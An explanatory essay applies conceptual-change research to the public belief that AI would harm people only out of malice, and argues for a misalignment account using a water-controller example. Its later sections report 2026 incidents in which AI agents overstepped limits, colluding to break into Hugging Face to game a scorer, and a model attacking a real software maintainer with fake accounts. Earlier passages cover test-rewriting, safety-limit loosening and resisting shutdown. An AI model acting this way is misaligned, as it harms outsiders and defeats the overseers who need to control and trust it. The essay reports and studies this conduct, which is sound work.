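# Correcting Public Misconceptions About AI Risk with Conceptual-Change Research

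## Conceptual change and why wrong mental models persist

Films about artificial intelligence (AI) often feature a machine that hates people and sets out to hurt them. Many researchers who worry about advanced AI instead describe a system that pursues some goal with little or no regard for people's interests, and harms them as a by-product or as a means to that goal. This section refers to these two explanations of harm as the malice account and the indifference account.

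Someone who holds the malice account already has a mental model of a dangerous AI, and a teacher or journalist has to contend with it. Psychologists and education researchers have studied this problem for decades as conceptual change, which is learning that reorganises or replaces an existing concept rather than adding a fact to it. Their classic experiments dealt with blood, heat, motion and the shape of the earth, not AI, so applying the findings to AI is an inference.

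In this literature, a mental model is a person's inner account of how something works, which they use to explain what it does and predict what it will do next. A misconception is a belief or mental model that conflicts with well-supported knowledge, a narrower meaning than the everyday one. Some people expect AI to bring catastrophe within ten years, and others think the whole worry is overblown. Neither view is a misconception, because the forecast is contested. But it is a misconception to think AI could hurt people only if it came to hate them, because a system can do damage in pursuit of a goal that has nothing to do with them.

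### Missing facts, false beliefs and wrong models

*Two Kinds and Four Sub-Types of Misconceived Knowledge, Ways to Change It*, by the psychologist Michelene Chi (2013), uses the circulation of blood to sort misconceptions by what it takes to change them. A student who has never heard that veins have valves is missing a fact, which a teacher can supply without disturbing anything else the student knows. A student who thinks that all blood vessels have valves holds a false belief, since arteries have none. A student who thinks that the heart puts oxygen into the blood and pumps it round the body in a single loop has a wrong model, made up of several connected beliefs that yield consistent answers. Blood actually makes two loops, one of them through the lungs, where it picks up oxygen.

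Directly contradicting a false belief is often enough to correct it. This is the principle behind refutation texts, in which the writer states a misconception, says it is wrong, and explains the correct account. Wrong mental models are harder to correct because people can fit the correction into the model they already have. Chi gives the example of a textbook sentence stating that blood goes to the lungs from the heart's right side and to the rest of the body from its left. A biologist would see that this contradicts the single-loop model. A student who holds that model thinks of the lungs as just another organ that needs oxygen, so she notices no contradiction, adds the sentence to what she knows, and keeps the wrong model.

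People can also know many correct facts and still hold a wrong model. Across several studies, Chi and her colleagues found 22 students with the single-loop model, who each held between five and 35 correct beliefs. Wrong models do sometimes change. Of eight students who started with the single-loop model, five had the correct one after reading a passage on circulation and explaining it to themselves. In a separate study of children's ideas about the earth, 12 of 20 understood it as a sphere by the fifth grade. Chi puts the success rate at over 60 percent, but this evidence covers only 28 people, and the children's figure reflects years of development and schooling rather than a particular lesson. In a more targeted experiment, college students who compared a diagram of their own single-loop model with a correct diagram before reading the passage learned more than students who had only explained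 the correct diagram to themselves.

The same absorption could easily happen with AI. People who attribute AI risk to malice may hear that an advanced system might pursue goals that conflict with human interests and take this as a description of an enemy. They may then agree with the teacher without changing their mental model.

### Four accounts of how concepts change

Researchers agree that learners bring their own ideas to a lesson, but they disagree about what those ideas are made of and therefore about what a teacher should do with them.

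In *Accommodation of a Scientific Conception*, Posner, Strike and colleagues (1982) at Cornell University proposed the account of conceptual change that later researchers have argued with. They drew on philosophers of science, chiefly Thomas Kuhn and Imre Lakatos, for the idea that scientists keep a central theory until it has accumulated problems it cannot solve and a promising rival is available. They proposed that students behave in much the same way. Before students give up a central concept, they must be somewhat dissatisfied with it. They must also find the new concept intelligible, meaning that they can picture a world in which it is true, and plausible, meaning that it seems able to solve the old concept's problems and fits the rest of what they know. Finally, the new concept must seem fruitful, meaning that it might explain things they had not yet asked about.

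Posner and colleagues illustrated this with interviews of physics students who had just finished a unit on Einstein's special theory of relativity. One student believed that time runs at the same rate everywhere. After reading a derivation showing that two clocks would disagree, she kept her belief by comparing time to potential energy, whose zero point a physicist can choose. A tutor on the same course accepted that moving rods shorten, but thought this was a trick of perception and that the rods themselves had not changed. Both kept their old views by finding a way to fit the new result into them, not out of laziness or stubbornness.

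A surprising fact often fails to change a learner's mind because the learner can doubt the observation, call it irrelevant, keep it separate from existing beliefs or reinterpret it to fit them, all of which are easier than rebuilding a central concept. Posner and colleagues therefore argue that a teacher should find an anomaly that the learner will recognise and feel obliged to resolve, and have an intelligible alternative ready. For the belief that AI risk comes from malice, a suitable anomaly would be a case in which a system did real damage and clearly had no malice. Learners could still dismiss the case as a bug or say that real AI will be different. Posner and colleagues did not test a teaching method, and they used their interviews as illustrations. They described conceptual change as gradual, with "many false starts and mistakes, and frequent reversals of direction", although later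 critics sometimes write as if they had expected sudden conversions.

Chi explains the most stubborn errors differently, as cases where the learner has put something in the wrong basic category. Thinking that a whale is a fish is a deeper error than misjudging its size, because the child will also assume that it has gills and other features of fish. Many students think of heat as a substance, and so believe that cold flows out of ice into water. Telling them that ice contains no cold does little good, because they can still assume that it contains something similar. That assumption is wrong because heat is a matter of how fast molecules move, and speed isn't something an object can contain.

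Chi describes a study by Law and Ogborne in which students wrote their own ideas about motion as rules in a computer program and then ran it. One student expected the program to give gravity as the cause of an apple's fall, but it did not. She rewrote the rule, got another wrong answer and rewrote it again. Although she was willing to change her mind, she never revised the underlying assumption that every motion needs some agent to supply it with force.

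Chi thinks that telling learners something belongs in a different category corrects their mistake only if they realise they have misclassified it and already know the right category. Children accept that whales are mammals because they already know about mammals. If learners lack the right category, the teacher has to teach it first. Chi's main example is the emergent process, in which a pattern arises from many small interactions without anyone directing it. Geese form a V because each bird seeks the spot with the least air resistance, without having the V in mind, whereas aeroplanes form one because the lead pilot tells the others where to go. In *Commonsense Conceptions of Emergent Processes* (2005), Chi suggested that people have a predisposition, perhaps innate, to interpret every process as something an agent brings about directly, as the lead pilot does.

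The geese example does not quite fit AI. Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system in effect pursues and what its makers or users want, so a misaligned system does pursue something, which makes it more like the pilot than the flock. Chi's theory can still help us ask what kind of error the malice account makes. The error may be only about the system's attitude towards people, with "it hates us" and "it does not care about us" as two values on one scale. In that case a flat contradiction should be enough. Or the error may be treating the system as the sort of thing that must have some feeling about people. Then people who are told that it does not hate anyone will only ask what it does feel, just as people who are told that "ice contains no cold" will ask what ice does contain. Chi's chart of categories offers little guidance here, since it lists living beings as responsive and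 artifacts as non-responsive, and a chatbot is a responsive artifact. Many people may have no ready category to move AI into, and on Chi's theory that is the hardest place to start from.

Stella Vosniadou, who began by studying young children's ideas about the earth, traces wrong mental models to assumptions formed well before school. *The Development of Students' Understanding of Science* (2019) holds that children organise everyday experience into framework theories, which are loose, unspoken, fairly coherent sets of assumptions about what kinds of things exist and what makes them act. Infants already distinguish things that start moving by themselves from things that do not, and children use this distinction to decide which new objects have intentions. Her earlier paper, *Capturing and modeling the process of conceptual change*, described such assumptions as constraints on how people interpret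 what they observe and what their culture tells them.

Learners who interpret science through a framework theory tend to produce hybrids of the two. Some children say that night falls because the sun goes behind the mountains and also because the earth moves, without connecting the two explanations. Others combine what they know into something more consistent. When told that the earth is round, for example, some conclude that it is round and flat like a pancake. Vosniadou regards hybrids as a normal product of intelligent learning. Teachers should therefore find out which assumptions learners start with, order the new material to take account of them, and expect intermediate stages. Conflicting evidence is still useful, chiefly for making learners aware of how their view differs from the scientific one. The theory predicts hybrids about AI too. A listener might accept the lesson about indifference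 but conclude that a machine starts out indifferent and turns vengeful when somebody tries to switch it off.

Andrea diSessa doubts that most learners have anything as organised as a theory. In his "knowledge in pieces" account, they have many small intuitions, which he calls phenomenological primitives, or p-prims, each abstracted from ordinary experience. One p-prim is that more effort brings more result. Another, familiar from pushing furniture, is that a thing keeps moving only as long as something keeps pushing it. People build an explanation from whichever pieces the situation calls up, so a student may explain the same physics in two incompatible ways in different settings.

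If diSessa's approach is right, learners hold separate pieces of knowledge that are true enough in their place, and the teacher's task is to help them connect the pieces properly and use the right one at the right time. Researchers on this side of the debate have objected to confronting misconceptions because doing so discards the material from which learners must build. The belief that AI would harm people out of malice would then come from applying one piece, the knowledge of what a grudge is, in the wrong place. Most people also already know that harm doesn't require malice, since they have killed insects with a car without disliking insects. Vosniadou objects that diSessa's approach gives no advice about intuitions that are of no use for the correct theory, and that it has trouble with the elaborate, theory-like misconceptions that do resist teaching.

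For AI, researchers could settle this dispute, at least in part, by asking each person more than one question. Suppose someone says AI would harm us out of hatred. If the answer comes from a coherent model, the same person should also predict that an AI without feelings would be safe and that treating AI kindly would lower the danger. If the person has only unconnected ideas, the answers will shift with the wording and the scenario. Researchers can't distinguish these cases with a single survey question, and the two call for different lessons.

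### Intuitions that outlast the lesson

All four accounts leave open what happens to the old idea once someone has learned the new one. Andrew Shtulman and Joshua Valcarcel investigated this in *Ghosts of Theories Past* (2011) by timing 65 undergraduates as they judged 200 statements about natural phenomena true or false, as quickly as they could without losing accuracy. The statements covered ten subjects, including astronomy, evolution, germs and fractions. Half had the same truth value in naive and scientific thinking, such as "the moon revolves around the earth." The rest were true in one and false in the other, such as "the earth revolves around the sun," which is true in astronomy but false to anyone judging by how the sky looks. If learning the science had overwritten the earlier idea, the students should have found both kinds of statement equally easy.

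Across the ten subjects, students averaged about 84 percent correct on the consistent statements and about 63 percent on the inconsistent ones. Students did worse on the inconsistent statements in every subject. Accuracy fell from 72 to 47 percent in evolution, and from 78 to 50 percent in mechanics, which is no better than guessing.

Errors alone are weak evidence of lingering intuitions, since a student who never learned the science would make them too. Response times are stronger evidence. Answers took between three and four seconds, and students were about a third of a second slower on the inconsistent statements. This delay was statistically reliable in eight of the ten subject areas. When only correct answers were counted, it was reliable in nine, so students who knew the right answer were still slower to give it when it went against intuition.

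Shtulman and Valcarcel also argued that the conflict is worse for theories that people give up late, such as those about motion and evolution, than for those they give up in early childhood. The accuracy figures support this, but the timing figures are inconsistent. The text of the paper reports a longer delay for the late topics, while its averages for each topic imply a shorter one, roughly 300 milliseconds against 376 for the early topics. Some individual items are also debatable, such as "being cold can make a person sick", which counts as false. These problems don't undermine the main result, which fits other work the paper cites. For instance, biology professors at Yale were slower and less accurate at classifying plants as living things than at classifying animals, a remnant of the childhood view that plants are not alive.

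The fuller version of the study, published in *Cognition* in 2012, used 150 students and again 200 statements, according to Scientific American, and found the same pattern. Its title states the conclusion that scientific knowledge suppresses earlier intuitions but does not supplant them. Shtulman wrote that such knowledge serves "to mask, rather than replace" what people first thought, as quoted in Occidental College's announcement.

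That changes what "correcting" a misconception can mean. A good lesson probably adds a better model and makes it the one the learner usually uses, without erasing the old one, which can return when the learner is hurried or has just seen a film about AI. Nobody has established by this method that beliefs about AI behave like beliefs about planets. If they do, a person who thoroughly understands the indifference account may still feel drawn to the malice account, and this would not mean that the lesson had failed.

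A quiz at the end of the hour is weak evidence of success. A delayed test, given days or weeks after the lesson, is a better guide because it shows whether the learning lasted. So is a transfer test, in which learners apply what they learned to a case they were not taught. For example, a class that has discussed a trading program might have to predict what a badly specified hospital scheduler would do. Learners who have only memorised that AI would not hate them would have no basis for a prediction.

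### The ozone hole and the greenhouse effect

Research on public understanding of climate change in the early 1990s suggests that a wrong mental model can be harmful even when people are worried about the right thing. Its method also applies to other risks.

Researchers who use the method begin with an expert model, usually a diagram of what causes what, based on specialists' knowledge. They then interview lay people, starting with very open questions to avoid introducing the experts' terms, and compare each person's answers with the diagram. This shows which links people are missing, which they have wrong, and which of their ideas are absent from the expert model. Because interviews take a long time and reach few people, the researchers then turn the interview material into a questionnaire and give it to a larger group to find out how common each belief is.

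People interviewed for *What Do People Know About Global Climate-Change* (Bostrom et al., 1994) thought global warming was bad and highly likely, and many believed it had already begun. They also tended to confuse it with the thinning of the ozone layer, which has a different main cause. Chlorofluorocarbons, gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans, destroy ozone high in the atmosphere, and the loss lets in more ultraviolet light. Warming comes mostly from carbon dioxide, a heat-trapping gas that people release mainly by burning coal, oil and gas.

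Read, Bostrom and colleagues (1994), in *What Do People Know About Global Climate Change?*, followed with a questionnaire for two convenience samples of well-educated people, who were not a cross-section of the public. Even these respondents had a poor grasp of carbon dioxide's role. According to Whitmarsh (2009), only 18 percent mentioned burning fossil fuels as a cause without a prompt. She points out that people do much better when they can choose from a list of causes. A checklist measures whether people recognise the right answer, so it can make them appear to have a mental model that they could not have produced on their own.

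Read and colleagues asked about remedies as well as causes. Confusing the causes does harm when it leads people to choose the wrong remedy. Someone who is worried about warming and willing to act, but thinks the ozone hole lets in the heat, has every reason to give up spray cans and no particular reason to burn less coal. After giving up spray cans, they may feel that the problem is being dealt with. People could make a similar mistake about AI. On the malice account, the obvious precaution is to keep machines from having emotions or to stay on good terms with them, and a polite system that shows no anger looks safe. Someone who holds the indifference account would want to know what the system is in effect pursuing and who can stop it.

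The ozone confusion did fade. In *Now What Do People Know About Global Climate Change?*, Reynolds, Bostrom and colleagues (2010) gave the same questionnaire to a similarly well-educated group in 2009, 17 years after the original survey in Pittsburgh, and found that people now rarely named ozone depletion as a cause of warming. This is encouraging, but the study compared two different groups of people, and it cannot separate the effect of teaching from that of a decade of news coverage or of the ozone layer dropping out of the headlines. And if Shtulman and Valcarcel are right, people may still hold an idea they no longer mention.

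The method's first step, drawing an expert model, is harder for AI than it was for climate change. Climate scientists agreed on the main cause of warming, but AI specialists agree on much less. An accurate diagram of AI risk would include some causal links that specialists agree on, such as the one from a badly chosen goal to unintended harm, and many that they dispute. A lay person whose view differs from the diagram on a disputed link has not made a mistake.

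## How an AI system can cause harm without wishing any

An AI system can cause unintended harm through misalignment, a mismatch between the goal it pursues and the one people intended. This can arise at two points. The designers may give the system the wrong target, which researchers call an outer alignment problem. Or the target may be right but the system may learn something else from its training, which *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (2022) calls an inner alignment problem. For example, a water controller trained only in wet months, when the river is always full, may learn to ignore the river even though its training score accounted for it correctly.

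The indifference account gets from this mismatch to harm in four steps:

1. The system selects actions that score well on some objective.
2. The objective leaves out, or gives too little weight to, something people value.
3. The system is capable enough for its choices to matter.
4. The action that scores best sacrifices whatever the objective neglects.

No feelings appear in the list. A small calculation shows how the steps fit together, and also where they might come apart.

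### A controller with 100 units of water

An imaginary controller divides 100 units of water a day between a factory's cooling system and a river. The cooling system gets a units and the river gets r, so a + r = 100. The controller scores every possible split and picks the one with the highest score.

Suppose the score is 3a, so each unit of cooling water adds three points and river water adds none. The controller sends all 100 units to the cooling system and scores 300. The river runs dry simply because its water doesn't count toward the score, and leaving even one unit there would lower the score by three points.

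A designer worried about the river might change the score to 3a + 2r to include it. The controller would still send the river no water, even though the river now has two-thirds as much weight as the cooling system. A unit of water earns two points in the river but three as cooling water, so each unit diverted to the river lowers the total by one. An even split would score 250, while sending all the water to the cooling system would score 300. Raising the river's weight slightly above three wouldn't produce a compromise either, because the controller would then send all the water to the river and the factory would overheat.

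The river gets more water if the score is 3a + 30 ln(1 + r). The natural logarithm, ln, rises steeply at first and then flattens, so each additional unit of river water adds less to the score than the one before. The ninth unit adds about 3.2 points, slightly more than the three it would add as cooling water, and the tenth adds about 2.9, slightly less. The controller therefore gives the river nine units and the cooling system 91. If the fish need 20 units, the designer should have written 63 instead of 30, which would have required knowing about the fish.

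A controller that hated the river would have a score such as 3a − 2r, and it too would send the river nothing. Nobody could tell from the dry riverbed which formula the controller was using. The formulas lead to different results only when there is water to spare. Suppose the cooling system can take at most 60 of the 100 units, and the controller can send the other 40 into the river or down a drain. With a score of 3a, it doesn't matter where the 40 units go, so the river may get them by chance. With 3a + 2r, the river gets all 40, and with 3a − 2r, they all go down the drain. In this example, slight concern for the river protects it only when that takes no water from cooling, while malice deprives the river of water even when cooling gains nothing.

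Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, make a similar distinction in more general mathematical terms. They note that an agent maximising the exact opposite of what its designer wants, as in the malice account, could do even worse than the catastrophes they study. Those catastrophes require only a very capable agent and an objective that poorly matches the designer's. As an extreme example, they describe a humanoid robot that falls over and stays down when an untrained neural network controls its joints. If the robot is instead superintelligent and maximises an arbitrary score computed from its camera images, it will do everything in its power to bring about high-scoring scenes, which may look nothing like the world people live in.

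### Objections to each step

Critics can deny that a system in everyday use has an objective. Developers often train a model by reinforcement learning, which adjusts its parameters towards behaviour that earns reward, and then release it with the parameters frozen. Marklund and colleagues concede that such a system is not explicitly optimising anything once people are using it, and they leave the question of when frozen systems are safe to future research. The usual reply is that training has already selected the behaviour. The blog essay *AI incompetence often comes from misalignment* describes a coding assistant that rewrites the tests so that its program passes, because training rewarded passing tests. A habit like that can fit an objective without the system calculating a score. But this reply works best for situations that resemble training, and it is less clear what a frozen model would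 pursue in very different ones.

How developers score the system also matters. Marklund and colleagues' argument applies to systems scored on outcomes, such as whether the patient recovered. It doesn't cover systems trained to imitate people, which are scored directly on their actions. But developers who want a machine to find a cure that no human knows will be tempted to reward the outcome, because the machine has no example to imitate.

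Marklund and colleagues accept that designers can fix any single flaw in an objective by adding what is missing, but argue that designers cannot list in advance every trick that an agent might use. They imagine a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid and is rewarded for having few outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit, so the agent loosens the limits. It also alters the simulator so that it keeps passing the tests. The utility could penalise both tricks once it noticed them.

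Marklund and colleagues support this with a theorem about how much information a safe objective must contain. The minimum, in bits, has the form D/p. The term p is the best chance that a fully informed agent would have, on average, of bringing about any one particular outcome, and D grows as safe outcomes become rarer. A small p raises the minimum because the agent may be unable to reach the first safe outcome listed in its objective, so the list must include others. For the grid agent, they suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes and that the list might need millions or billions of entries, which nobody could supply.

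The size of the bound depends heavily on such guesses. In the simplified version of the problem, suppose that one outcome in a thousand is safe, that any given outcome is attainable one time in a million, and that the designer wants 99 percent safety. The minimum is then just over a megabyte. More might be needed, but a lower limit that small rules out very little. The theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. A second version relaxes this assumption by letting outcomes fall into groups of equal value. Human preferences have much more pattern than that, and a model trained on human writing has presumably learned a good deal of it. The theorem is therefore a reason to doubt that patching will always work, but much weaker evidence that patching will fail for the systems companies actually build.

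Ordinary access becomes dangerous when an AI system is good at using it. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2014), in *The Myth Of AI*, argued instead that the danger lies in the actuator, the part of a machine that acts on the physical world. He imagined cheap printed drones that kill people, and asked whether it matters if terrorists, an AI or even a random process sends them out. Lanier has a point, since a system with no way to affect anything can do little harm, and restricting what it can touch is a sensible precaution. But his random process is dangerous only because the drone is already a weapon. As Marklund and colleagues observe, an agent that made random changes to the grid's software would probably cause a few minor problems, since it takes considerable skill even to write a change that the engineers will accept.

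A system clever enough to do great damage might well also be clever enough to know what people meant, but that knowledge alone would not prevent harm. If the water controller's score were 3a, it would leave the river dry even with a perfect understanding of fish, because that understanding would not change which split scored best. In *If We Succeed*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2022) proposes changing the objective so that knowing what people want would affect what the machine does. Its task would be to satisfy people's preferences, and it would start out unsure what they are and treat what people say and do as evidence. Russell lists hard problems that remain, among them that people often act against their own preferences and that those preferences change.

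The last step needs the most qualification, because a high-scoring action sacrifices what the score leaves out only if that competes with what the score includes. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a case where a person cares about several attributes of the world, the robot's score depends on only some of them, and all of them draw on limited resources. They prove that if the robot settles on a final state, every attribute missing from its score ends up at its lowest possible value. If a missing attribute were above its minimum, the robot could lower it a little and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that is scored, so it would not yet have settled. This is what happened to the river under the 3a formula.

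Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that such an ending is not necessarily bad. It leaves the person worse off only if the missing attribute can fall far enough to do harm and the trade eventually stops being worthwhile, for instance because each further gain matters less than the one before. In their example, the owners of a website that recommends content care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but the system's score covers only the first two. Overall value rises at first, then levels off and falls, so anyone who checked early would conclude that the system was working well.

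They also describe ways to avoid this outcome. The robot could keep the neglected attributes unchanged, although that is difficult when nobody has listed them. People could regularly revise the objective or switch the robot off, provided it changes the world slowly enough for them to keep up. Marklund and colleagues show that limiting how hard a system optimises can make even a crude objective useful. The four steps therefore lead most directly to disaster when a highly capable system pursues a fixed objective as hard as it can and nobody corrects it. Experts disagree about how closely future systems will fit that description.

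### Why opposite goals can lead to the same behaviour

Suppose the water controller's score adds up from day to day. With a score of 3a, it gets 300 points a day, which comes to 3,000 if it runs for ten days but only 1,200 if the operators switch it off after four. Now take a controller with the opposite goal, whose score of 2r depends only on the river. It gets 200 points a day, or 2,000 in ten days and 800 in four. The two controllers would divide the water in opposite ways, but each would score higher by staying on, and each would score higher with 150 units of water than with 100.

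Very different goals can give an AI system the same reason to gain resources or avoid shutdown, because both help with almost anything else it might pursue. Researchers call this instrumental convergence. The physicist Stephen Hawking made the argument in a 2015 question-and-answer session on Reddit, republished in *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (Tegmark, 2015). A biologist had written that living things compete because natural selection favours those that reproduce, and that a designed machine need not have the urge to compete. Hawking agreed that people should not assume an AI will have the goals of an evolved creature. But he thought, following the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, that an extremely intelligent AI would probably seek survival and resources anyway, as a step towards whatever goal it had.

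According to instrumental convergence, a machine that blocks its own off switch had a reason to prevent the shutdown all along, and the attempt to shut it down only gave it the occasion to act. An onlooker who watches it do this, or take water that a town needs, will probably see an enemy defending itself. Hawking's statement that the AI would develop a "drive to survive" doesn't help much, because it sounds like the kind of biological urge he had warned against assuming.

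The argument that a machine will resist being switched off holds only under certain conditions. A controller that scores each day separately gains nothing today from being on tomorrow. One that cannot affect the switch, or cannot represent the possibility of being switched off, will not resist. Even a controller that could resist may serve its objective worse by doing so. The objective can also remove the motive to resist. In Russell's design, the machine is uncertain about what people want, so an operator reaching for the switch is evidence that continuing would be a mistake. He cites a mathematical result that, under the model's assumptions, such a machine never has a reason to prefer that people be unable to turn it off.

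### Where the familiar phrases come from

In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), a chapter in the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that the AI feels neither hatred nor love for people, but that "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else." People often repeat this line, usually on its own, as if it applied to AI in general. In the chapter, it concludes a scenario in which an AI acquires molecular nanotechnology (machines that build things atom by atom) within about a week and can then rearrange the whole solar system. Yudkowsky presented the details as speculation and wrote that the outcome is fatal if the AI does not take into account what its rearranging does to living things. Newcomers who read only the quoted line can learn that the AI is not malicious, but they get little idea of why it would use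 anyone's atoms.

Russell (2014) gave the most mathematical short version of the argument in *Of myths and moonshine*, his contribution to the discussion of Lanier's November 2014 piece on the website Edge. If a system's objective depends on only some of the variables it can affect, the system "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and one of those may be something people care about. The water controller with a score of 3a is the smallest possible case, with two variables and one of them missing from the score. By 2022 Russell was making the stronger claim that a highly competent machine and people's imperfect ability to state their preferences were enough "to assure catastrophe". The 2014 wording is safer to teach because "often" fits the conditions that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell later found.

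The Edge discussion also suggests that even people who think about technology for a living can easily misread the argument. Four days after Lanier's piece appeared, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that had long argued for taking the risk seriously, published *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014). The institute complained that some contributors had misunderstood the standard case and had probably not yet read the book under discussion, Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

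Hawking said "The real risk with AI isn't malice but competence" in reply to a teacher who regularly had "The Terminator Conversation" with students. The teacher thought that the media had exaggerated the danger and that the real problem was the unpredictability of any complicated code. Hawking agreed that malice wasn't the problem, but he was worried about a system that works extremely well, not about unpredictable code. In his next sentence, which people quote less often, he added that the trouble comes if the system's goals "aren't aligned with ours". Without that condition, people could conclude that any very capable AI is dangerous, including one that does exactly what they want.

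### Misuse, malfunction and consciousness

The indifference account differs from misuse in that nobody wants the harm to happen. If criminals use an AI system to break into a hospital's computers, they want the harm, and the system may have done exactly what they asked. Russell treats misuse as a separate problem, and a more accurate objective would not solve it, because a system that faithfully serves its users will also serve criminals. The categories can overlap. Russell imagines a villain who tries to take over the world but deploys a badly designed system and ends up destroying the world instead. The villain wanted power, but the system's objective would cause the destruction.

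One test for malfunction is whether the harm would shrink if the system were better at what it does. *AI incompetence often comes from misalignment* describes a military drone that shoots a child. The drone may have aimed badly, in which case better aim would have saved the child. Or it may have learned to shoot people in hats, because all the soldiers in its training data wore hats and the civilians did not. If it shot the child for wearing a hat, better aim would make it more dangerous.

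A reader of the essay objected that "misalignment" had become too vague, since any bug is a departure from what somebody wanted. Asking whether greater skill would reduce the harm clears up some of this vagueness, but not all. The essay also counts chatbots' invented facts as misalignment, on the grounds that training rewards a confident guess and gives no credit for admitting ignorance. That may well explain why chatbots guess. But a chatbot that knew more would need to guess less often, so greater skill would reduce the harm, as it does with a malfunction. Such cases seem to be a mixture of misalignment and malfunction.

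An account of AI risk depends on consciousness if its prediction would change were the system found to feel nothing. The malice account depends on it because hatred is a feeling, but the indifference account does not, since the water controller only does arithmetic and the river still runs dry. Russell writes that the dangerous objectives would be ones people had put in themselves, with no need for a consciousness that invents its own. The indifference account also doesn't imply that AI systems lack feelings, because a conscious system could have a badly chosen objective too. The word "indifference" is slightly misleading, because it suggests a mind that could have cared about people and didn't, whereas the account requires only that people's interests carry too little weight in whatever determines the system's choices.

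## Where indifference is an incomplete description, and where experts disagree

The water controller is easy to diagnose because anyone can read its formula. Nobody can read a large AI model's objective that way, and during 2026 several such models attacked outsiders in ways that resemble a film plot more than the dry riverbed does. These incidents make the lesson "indifferent, not malicious" somewhat harder to defend. For each one, it helps to ask what the system was pursuing, what it registered about the harm, and whether hostility explains anything that pursuing a task does not.

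Investigators mostly answer such questions by reading the reasoning text a model writes before it acts. When they report that an agent "knew" or "wanted" something, they usually mean that the agent wrote that it did, and this text may not accurately reflect what drove its behaviour.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from the safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the incident. They published their findings as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

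OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents hacking exercises. Each agent had to break into a practice program and bring back a piece of data as proof. OpenAI intended the agents to work alone. Some of the exercises were impossible, and agents stuck on these began looking for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents exchanged messages, and about 700 of them later attacked Hugging Face.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the proof without doing the exercise, but they had read a paper about the exercises and concluded that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained it. They broke into another company largely to learn how to fool that check. As METR understands it, OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the answer they already had.

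METR had an AI model sort the stated motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. An agent could have several motives. Ninety-seven wanted access to the scorer or information about it, 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 wanted to help other agents. None of the categories involved a wish to hurt Hugging Face or its users. METR did not have time to check the sorting carefully, but the differences are large enough that the pattern would hold even if the model made many errors.

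The agents often wrote that the attack was outside their assignment, and some asked whether it was ethical, but these doubts rarely stopped them. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." In about 1,300 transcripts, METR found only three to six cases of an agent considering telling a human, and no agent did so.

Hostility explains very little of this. The water controller example showed that malice and indifference lead to different behavior when harm gains the system nothing, and METR describes an agent in roughly that position. The agent had gained the power to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines but held back because of the "huge ethical risks", though it went on using stolen credentials. An attacker that hated the company would have had good reason to use that power. One of the leading agents also seems to have given up once the search found nothing connected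 to its own exercise, although its transcript ends soon afterwards and it may have run out of budget.

Strict indifference does not fit either. A system that gave outsiders no weight would have had no reason to spare the machines. One agent also vetoed a plan to email a researcher because it judged the plan manipulative, which a strictly indifferent agent would not have done. The formula 3a + 2r, which gives the river some weight but less than the cooling system, fits better than 3a.

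The agents also showed a good deal of regard for one another. Several ran an experiment that might help the others, accepting that their own exercise would almost certainly fail as a result. A learner who has heard only that AI systems care about nothing except their goal would not expect this. They might mistake it for a conspiracy, because the agents were cooperating to cheat and the two can look alike from the outside.

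METR's evidence has large gaps. The investigators could not question the main model involved, and they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models OpenAI had been putting through the exercises, to read the transcripts. The terms of the investigation excluded how the behaviour arose in training and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, although METR says the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions except where its report notes otherwise. METR therefore found no sign of hostility in the agents in one episode, which does not show that the model could not be hostile.

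### An attack on a real person in a UK test

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, had a similar incident that month with Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5. The institute had deliberately left internet access on during its hacking exercises, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that the attempt caused no real-world harm.

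The model had referred to the people it was attacking as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. If it took them for characters, neither malice nor indifference towards real people would describe its behaviour accurately. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that, in August, the institute did not yet know when the model had understood that its actions were real.

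To find out, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the episode in simulation. A model on a long task periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took a summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then either let the model continue or asked it direct questions. After about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds, but even with all 16 additions it still attacked in every run.

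Ignorance alone can't explain that result, but the model also didn't behave as if it clearly recognized the harm and was indifferent to it. When asked whether the maintainer was real, it often gave poor arguments that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained instructions for an AI coding assistant, but a human who used such an assistant would have the same file. Every clearly invalid argument that Järviniemi and colleagues found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that the motive was to finish the task, but they describe their evidence for the cause as indirect.

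In one variation, the researchers added a section headed DO NOT ATTACK to the summary. The model still attacked in three of 25 runs, which they reasonably find worrying. Still, adding this order greatly reduced the attacks, whereas the sixteen facts about a person already in the summary had made no difference to how often the model attacked. A system would behave this way if it gave far more weight to instructions than to the interests of strangers. That is close to the indifference account, although the researchers did not design the experiment to test it.

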